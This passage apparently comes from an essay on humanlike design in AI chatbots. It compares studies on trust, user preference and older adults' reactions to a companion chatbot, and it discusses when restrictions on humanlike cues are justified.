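Schimmelpfennig and colleagues oppose uniform restrictions. They base this on the lack of an overall effect on trust and on the apparent differences between countries. About 80% of the people in their first study wanted a more humanlike system. This preference is a good reason not to remove humanlike cues without some evidence of harm, but people can want a feature that misleads them.

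Not everyone wants AI to seem more human. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar. Those who saw it as more humanlike were less inclined to use it, while those who found it authentic and felt socially close to it were more inclined. The headline overstates the finding, because everyone used the same chatbot and nobody chose between designs, but the study does suggest that an AI companion can be good company without seeming human.

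The two sides are closer than they appear. Akbulut and colleagues also doubt that one standard approach could suit every use, and both papers come from researchers who worked at Google or Google DeepMind. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do before the evidence is in. An experiment that finds no average effect in a short, harmless conversation is a fair argument against restricting every chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about a companion app, where a few very attached users could suffer most of the harm and hardly affect the average.
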